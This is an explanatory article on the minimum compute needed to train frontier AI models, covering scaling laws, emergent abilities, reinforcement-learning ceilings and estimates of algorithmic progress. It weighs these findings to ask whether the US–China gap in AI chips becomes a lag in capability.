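# Minimum training scale for frontier AI, and whether a hardware gap between nations becomes a capability gap

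## What could "minimum training scale" mean?

Minimum training scale is the least computation a developer needs to train an AI model to a given standard. Developers train their leading models on large clusters of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. A company or country with few such chips may reach the same standard later, or never. The United States and China are the main case. Both have developers at or near the frontier, which is the best capability any model has reached at a given date. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips.

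People use "minimum scale" for several different claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers build a model and how people measure the work that goes into it.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of calculations, called its architecture. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model in batches. After each batch, a procedure compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently and reproduce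 much of what the text contained.

After pre-training, the model still only continues text. Post-training trains it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a maths problem, the score can simply be whether the final answer is right. This kind of training has produced the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

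Post-training used to take a negligible share of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it estimates that post-training took roughly 20% of the compute budget. The research organisation Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. It can grow that fast only until it reaches the size of the whole budget.

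Those operations also improved the model more than the same number of pre-training operations would have. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks it likely that o1 was built from GPT-4o with reasoning training that used less than a tenth of the compute of the original pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer on each question, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training. Even so, the total number of operations used to train a model is now a less reliable measure of its ability than it once was.

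### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model, including pre-training and post-training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Chip makers rate their chips in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, a chip's rating is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

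There are two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the six comes from. To process a token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The word "active" matters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for any one token. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 30 billion at a time takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 30 billion.

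The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they actually deliver. They lose most of the rest waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, and run them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

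10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Training an ordinary model with 400 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens would use the same amount of compute. Pre-training Llama 3 405B took slightly more, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both totals exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Lawmakers chose that threshold to decide which developers to scrutinise, and it is not evidence that any capability begins there.

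The hardware formula also shows how a chip shortage lengthens a single run. With half the chips, the run takes 180 days. With 1,000 chips, it takes 900 days, and the model arrives more than two years after the one from the full cluster. A developer can in principle make up for missing chips in any one run by training for longer, but competitors continue to advance in the meantime.

When Erben and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is harmless when the quantities of interest differ tenfold. Estimates are much less certain when a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware. Epoch AI attaches an uncertainty of a factor of about 31 in either direction to its most speculative figures, such as the one for GPT-4, which relied on second-hand reports. Figures this uncertain provide almost no support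 for a claim that one secretive developer used twice the training compute of another.

### Final runs, research and inference

Before the final training run that produces a released model, developers test ideas at small scale, generate data, and train models that fail or that they never release. Research compute is the operations spent on this earlier work. Inference compute is the operations used to run the trained model.

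Developers spend far more on compute for research than for final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. Using the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, they put the share at 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax.

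These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%. Neither problem changes the broad finding that the final run accounts for a minor part of what a developer spends.

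The line between training and research is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model has written), even for samples that the developer throws away. It leaves out exploratory research, failed experiments, and the training of the "teacher" in distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Leaving out the teacher can exclude most of the compute that a model depends on. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute that had gone into the teacher. Nobody could have made it with so little compute without the teacher.

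A single inference request uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular model answers requests from hundreds of millions of people, and total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, because the model has to generate attempts before anyone can score them. Developers therefore often need the same chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model at once, and a developer short of hardware has to choose among these uses.

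### Four claims under one name

The strictest claim is that a capability never appears below some amount of training compute, whatever a developer does with the methods available at the time. This is a claim about how models learn, and one success cannot establish it. A developer who reaches a capability with 10^25 FLOP has shown that 10^25 is enough, but somebody would have to try 10^24 to find out whether that would also work. Any threshold will also depend on the capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth or less of what OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3 in the same year.

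A weaker claim concerns the price of a fixed capability: the budget that gets a competent developer to, say, last year's best test score. This needs no sudden step. Ability can rise smoothly with compute and there will still be some amount that reaches the chosen score. The price also carries a date, because better methods and data keep lowering it, a process known as algorithmic progress. Pilz and colleagues cite a standard image-recognition task on which training to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. (Cheaper chips account for some of that fall. Measured in FLOP it would be smaller.)

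The cost of staying at the frontier can rise even as the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. An "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level. A "performance effect" lets every developer get more from the same budget, including those with the largest budgets, who use the gain to move further ahead. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to use its efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of spending less.

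The compute needed to reach a fixed capability can fall while the compute needed to match the largest training runs rises. As a hypothetical example, suppose that passing a certain programming exam takes 10^25 FLOP this year, which is also the size of the largest training run. Better methods cut the exam's requirement to a third each year, while the largest runs grow fourfold a year, roughly the growth Heim and Koessler report since 2010.

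| | Compute needed to pass the exam | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Next year | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

A developer who can use 10^25 FLOP throughout starts level with the leader. Two years later, it has nine times the compute needed to pass the exam, but a sixteenth of what the leader uses. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, has grown ninefold without buying any chips, while the leader's has grown 144-fold. The minimum has therefore fallen if it means the compute needed to pass the exam, and risen if it means the compute needed to match the leader.

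The example assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time and that nobody learns from anyone else's models. Pilz and colleagues make the same simplifications. The cost of reaching the frontier matters only while being there is an advantage, and they also describe a case in which that advantage fades. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra compute could barely improve them and smaller developers could catch up.

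The last claim is about the whole research programme behind a model, including its failures. If final runs take a tenth of the spending, the programme costs ten times as much as the run. A follower may be able to spend less, because it can read the leaders' papers, train on the outputs of their models, or stop exploring alternatives once it knows that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

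### Ratios and months

A compute gap is the ratio between the AI compute available to two countries or developers. A capability lag is the time since the world's best model was about as capable as the follower's best model is now. If the best Chinese model today matches the world's best model from last February, the lag is the number of months since February, regardless of how many chips either side owns.

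Converting the compute ratio into a lag in months requires knowing at least how fast the largest training runs are growing. In the table above, they grow fourfold a year, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute can match the run the leader made a year earlier. If they grew sixteenfold a year, the same follower would be only six months behind. Neither figure accounts for better methods or for anything the follower learns from the leader.

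The ratio depends on the kind of compute. Based on figures from Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research and development compute, but only about 15 times as much on final training runs, over slightly different periods. There are even more ways to compare countries, because a nation's total stock of chips includes many that serve customers or belong to firms that train no large models. A country with a small stock can also allocate most of it to one developer.

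## Do some capabilities appear only above a certain amount of compute?

If a capability required a minimum amount of compute, test scores plotted against training compute would stay at the level of guessing and then rise. Researchers have plotted many graphs with this shape. They have also found that a model's error in predicting text, which pre-training reduces, falls smoothly as compute increases. Since 2022 they have argued over which kind of curve better describes what a model can do.

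### Prediction error falls smoothly

Researchers call this error the loss. For each token in a text, they take the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%.

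In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss follows a power law in parameters, data and training compute, so each tenfold increase in one of them reduces the loss by the same factor, as long as nothing else is in short supply. They advised developers to use additional compute mainly to train larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

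That advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The earlier error came partly from measuring losses partway through training runs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, had not yet fallen as it would have in a run planned to end at that point, so short training looked worse than it was. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on over four times as many tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

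*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that changing the balance between model size and training data cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. A minimum measured for PaLM-sized models under the old advice would therefore have been about four times too high.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

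L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The A term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the B term is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were about 1.69 for E, 406 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. The table below applies the formula to Chinchilla, a model with a tenth of its compute, and two models with more, scaling parameters and tokens by the same factor each time.

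| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 2.04 | 13.0% |
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |

Ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4%. The percentage is small because no amount of training can remove 1.69 of the loss. The removable part falls from 0.25 to 0.17, a drop of 29%, and the next tenfold increase removes another 29% of what is left. The exact percentage depends on the exponents (it would be about a third if both were 0.35), but every curve of this form falls smoothly, without a threshold.

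A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when it gains an ability suddenly. Suppose one token in 10,000 is part of an addition problem, and a model abruptly learns to add, cutting its loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. Its overall loss would fall by 0.0002, which nobody would notice on a graph.

### Some test scores jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, accepted that loss had fallen predictably over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, but argued that scores on particular tasks had not always risen as predictably. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they listed the training compute of the model in which each ability appeared.

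Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, models needed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to do better than guessing.

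GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test even at full size, and its developers suspected that the architecture was at fault. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design, in several sizes. The version trained with about ten times as much compute as the 3 × 10^23 FLOP version did markedly better. More compute was therefore enough without a new architecture, but nobody could have known this from GPT-3's results.

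These numbers are rough because each one comes from the smallest model that succeeded among those tested. The largest version of GPT-3 used about 13 times as much training compute as the second largest, so an ability that appeared only in the largest could have begun anywhere between them. The compute needed also varied between developers. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for the arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with a fifth of that. On 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance, a PaLM model with fewer parameters and less training compute did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggested that better data and differences in architecture might explain this, and they warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

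### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers marked the answers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two marking schemes that give no credit for nearly right answers. One gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the right option above all the others.

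Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at one step do not affect the others, it completes the task with probability p^10. Suppose also, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step.

| Training compute | Success at one step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Success at the whole task |
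|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10^22 FLOP | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 97.5% | 9.75 | 78% |

The smallest model already gets more than half of the steps right, but it looks incapable when graded on whole tasks. On a 50-question test, it would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting none right, and a researcher would probably record that it lacked the ability.

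Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

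This is good evidence that many capabilities exist in partial form well below their supposed thresholds, but the thresholds still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a customer will not pay for a tax return that is only nine-tenths correct. In the example, a user who needs the task done half the time needs somewhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and one who needs it done three-quarters of the time needs nearly 10^25. Both are real minimums, even though the model does not change suddenly at either point.

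### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

The way tests are scored does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies throughout the larger runs and compared each copy's loss with its scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of maths word problems), models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to improve.

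Two details count against the idea that marking alone explains the thresholds. One of the eight tests that improved from the start, RACE, is a multiple-choice reading exam marked in the same way as MMLU, one of the four with a threshold. Du and colleagues also marked the two exams with continuous scores. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer still showed the bend at about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, had improved somewhat before that, but Du and colleagues argued that this need not mean better performance on the task.

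A threshold in loss is still some way from a threshold in FLOP. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can reach the same loss at different cost. The number 2.2 also applies only to that body of text and that way of cutting it into tokens, so it cannot go straight into Hoffmann's formula. A loss threshold can rule out small models altogether, however. By that formula, a model with one billion parameters would never get below a loss of about 2.04, however much text it trained on, because its size alone adds 0.35 to the unavoidable 1.69. (This pushes the formula far outside the range in which anyone fitted it.)

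Others have found similar patterns in small experiments. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that models of different sizes, except the smallest, learned to resume a sequence they had seen earlier once they reached nearly the same loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the link between loss and ability can break down completely on material unlike the training data. Chance also affects which abilities a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices. The results fell into two clusters, even when measured with a continuous score. Near a threshold, more compute may therefore raise the odds that a training run produces an ability, and a developer who can afford only one run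 may miss it by chance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that developers can lower the threshold by fine-tuning a model on the task. They tested partly trained copies of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on examples of the task. With both methods, performance stayed flat and then rose as the models became stronger, but the rise began in weaker models after fine-tuning, and in still weaker ones with more fine-tuning data.

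They used this shift to predict where the rise would begin for models that had only the examples in the prompt. On four tests, their predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases, they could predict an ability using models with a quarter of the compute it would need. These predictions are useful, but an error of 0.1 in loss is larger than it sounds, because it corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute in the table for Chinchilla.

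The finding means that a developer short of chips can make up for some of the missing scale on a task by training on that task directly. This may not help on tasks for which nobody has prepared examples, and much of the appeal of frontier models is that they can handle such tasks.

### Facts take up space

The firmest lower bounds concern memory. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained and could calculate how much each model had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This was true across a wide range of model sizes and several architectures.

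Each biography gives a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a field of study and an employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists. These facts amount to about 47 bits per person, excluding the name. At two bits per parameter, a model needs at least 23 million parameters to store the facts for a million people. Better reasoning would not lower that minimum, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. A model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

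The training compute this requires depends on the developer's methods. If each biography is 100 tokens long and appears 1,000 times in training, a million biographies come to 10^11 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Doubling the number of people doubles both the parameters and the tokens needed, so compute rises fourfold. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model stores about 1 bit per parameter after only 100 exposures. A developer could therefore double the model's size, show it each biography a tenth as often, and store the same facts with a fifth of the compute.

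The quality of the text matters even more. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful information as it would have without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Real models seem to follow the same rule for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint from the company Pine AI, Li (2026) asked open-weight models 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known museum opened. Across 93 models, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, even though small models had become much better at reasoning over the same period. Li discarded any question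 that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly. This will have made the link with size look tidier than it is, but it less easily explains why scores for a given size did not improve over time.

Even for knowledge, the link to compute is weaker in mixture-of-experts models. Li found that what these models know depends more on their total parameters than on the ones they use for each token, and only the latter count towards training compute. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models with 32 experts used under 9% of their parameters at a time and lost only about a quarter of their storage capacity. The storage limit also applies only to what a model knows unaided, so a developer can get around much of it by giving the model a search engine.

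### Reinforcement learning has ceilings of its own

All of the thresholds so far concern pre-training. Reinforcement learning has a different curve, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring it, mostly on maths problems. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They found that a model's score on problems kept out of training follows an S-shape:

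score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain by ten times M and 99% by a hundred times M. After that, more compute adds almost nothing. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results over the next 50,000.

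The ceiling depended on the method. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% of problems to 61%. Without this change, no amount of compute would have taken a developer past 52%, and the developer might have concluded that the model was too small. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so it is risky to choose a method from small-scale tests.

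Model size also matters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that the larger model in these experiments matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and then overtook it. Pre-training the larger model would have taken more compute, so the total saving was smaller. Still, a developer who uses less compute for pre-training may need more for reinforcement learning later.

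It is unclear how much can be concluded from these ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flattening usually appears only late, beyond most groups' budgets, and that before then a formula with no ceiling fits just as well. The paper's predictions of maths scores were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and its predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Khatri and colleagues' longest prediction also covered a doubling. Neither result is enough to predict what a hundred times the compute would do.

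A model's low score before reinforcement learning can also be a poor guide to its score afterwards. According to Epoch AI, this training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American maths competition. Epoch AI estimates that the training used a fifth as much compute as the underlying model's pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put the figure at under 4%. Epoch AI adds that the method depends on a strong pre-trained model, so it reduces the need for scale but does not remove it.

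### Longer reasoning in place of a larger model

A developer can also use more compute after training. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result and run through all its layers again for the next step. In one example from Wei and colleagues' list, writing out the working helped with eight-digit addition in models trained with as little as 9 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3, answering directly, had needed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3,500 times as much, for sums with only four or five digits. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on sums, while GPT-3 had only seen a few in its prompt.

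Step-by-step reasoning also had a compute threshold, at least at first. Asking LaMDA to reason in steps improved its answers to maths word problems only in versions trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, although smaller versions could also produce steps.

Another option is to let the model try many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the model succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The weakest model in the ten-step example succeeds 0.6% of the time. With 100 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, a higher success rate than a single attempt by a model with 100 times its training compute.

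Making 100 attempts with the small model takes more compute on every question than making one with the large model. Suppose that both models follow the Chinchilla proportions, about 20 tokens per parameter, and write 1,000 tokens per attempt. They would have about 3 billion and 29 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, 100 attempts by the small model take about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, and one attempt by the large model takes about a tenth of that. Training the large model takes about 10^23 FLOP more, so the small model uses less compute overall until it has answered roughly 180 million questions. A research group with a few thousand hard problems would therefore use much less compute by making extra attempts with the small model. A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass 180 million questions and use less by training the large one. Many developers also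 put extra compute into training small models, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that makes them cheap to run.

Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise a right answer. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language or run a program against tests, but nobody has a quick way to check whether a business plan is sound. Attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same places, so the formula overestimates the chance of success. No amount of thinking will recover a fact the model never stored, such as the date a museum opened.

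o1 had more training and more time to reason than GPT-4o, and the extra training helped it learn to use that time. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 therefore does not show how much training a given amount of extra reasoning can replace.

### No single figure for general capability

A threshold in FLOP therefore means little unless it specifies the method, the task and the required success rate. The thresholds in Wei and colleagues' list range from 9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of about 28,000, and better methods have been lowering them since. Nobody has measured a fixed amount of compute below which general capability is impossible, and the known thresholds shift so much that there is little reason to expect one.

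Further jumps could still occur at scales that researchers have studied less. PaLM, the largest model in that list, used about a fifteenth of the compute of Llama 3 405B, and GPT-3's failure at Word in Context shows that performance can stay flat up to the largest model tested and improve just beyond that scale. But the evidence suggests that a developer with too little compute would more likely have less capable models than be shut out of whole categories of task. Its models would fail more often on long tasks, know fewer obscure facts, and need more attempts or more specialised training to get the same results.

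## How fast does the required compute fall, and what delay does a compute gap imply?

The rate of algorithmic progress determines how soon a smaller developer can reach a capability that only the largest can reach today. If the required compute falls to a third each year, a developer with a fixed ninth of the leader's compute can reach the same capability two years later. If it falls to a sixteenth each year, the delay is under ten months. Nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates for pre-training, and their margins of error run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

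### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure how fast the required compute falls is to compare an old model and a new one trained with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used other GPT models to see how much extra compute such an improvement used to require, and estimates that the required compute falls by a factor of two to five each year. A comparison of only two models can be misleading, so most researchers use many.

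*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The equation resembles Hoffmann's formula, with an added term that makes each parameter and token count for more in later years. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the fit implied that developers needed only half as much compute to match an earlier result after 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), usually rounded to three. The figure describes pre-training before reasoning models existed, so it is best treated as a historical rate.

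For a more recent estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale.) They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at models that Meta had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute. Three generations of its Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and capability stays the same, the logarithm of compute can fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Compute itself then falls by a factor of e^1.77, which is about six.

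The estimated rate depends heavily on k. It is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all their models at once, the rate dropped to 2.7-fold. This estimate is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the improvement from methods is attributed to compute.

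*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. It estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone has first reached it. For each level of a widely used index of test scores, the author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line fell 16-fold a year and a weighted average fell about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

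These rates soon lead to very different predictions. Suppose a capability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in required compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold | 1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^19 |

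The last figure in the table is hard to believe. Under the Chinchilla proportions, 9 × 10^19 FLOP trains a model with under a billion parameters, while 2 × 10^25 trains one with about 400 billion. The small model would have too few parameters to hold most of the information stored in the large one. Required compute may have fallen 60-fold a year for two unusually fast years, or for a few narrow skills, but it probably cannot fall that fast for three years across general capability.

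### Why the estimates disagree

The most common objection to the 16-fold and 60-fold figures is that each line rests on a handful of models. The line for one level of the index implied that the required compute fell about 30,000-fold a year, while the line for another implied only a twofold fall. Some lines also begin with a model that used compute inefficiently. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less estimated compute about a week later, too soon for better methods to explain the difference. Ho and colleagues give a similar example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the required compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

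Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the MIRI estimate lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the result does not depend entirely on Grok 3. Other biases are harder to remove. Newer models may have been trained on material resembling the tests. Reasoning models use more compute on each question, which the method does not count. And because the method uses the lowest compute figure at each level, it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated.

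Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their data can give a slow or a fast rate depending on the measure. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods compared, or about 3.5-fold a year from midpoint to midpoint. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached a low score (15% after allowing for guessing) shrank 50-fold in about two years, or sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it shrank about 8,000-fold, or roughly 90-fold a year.

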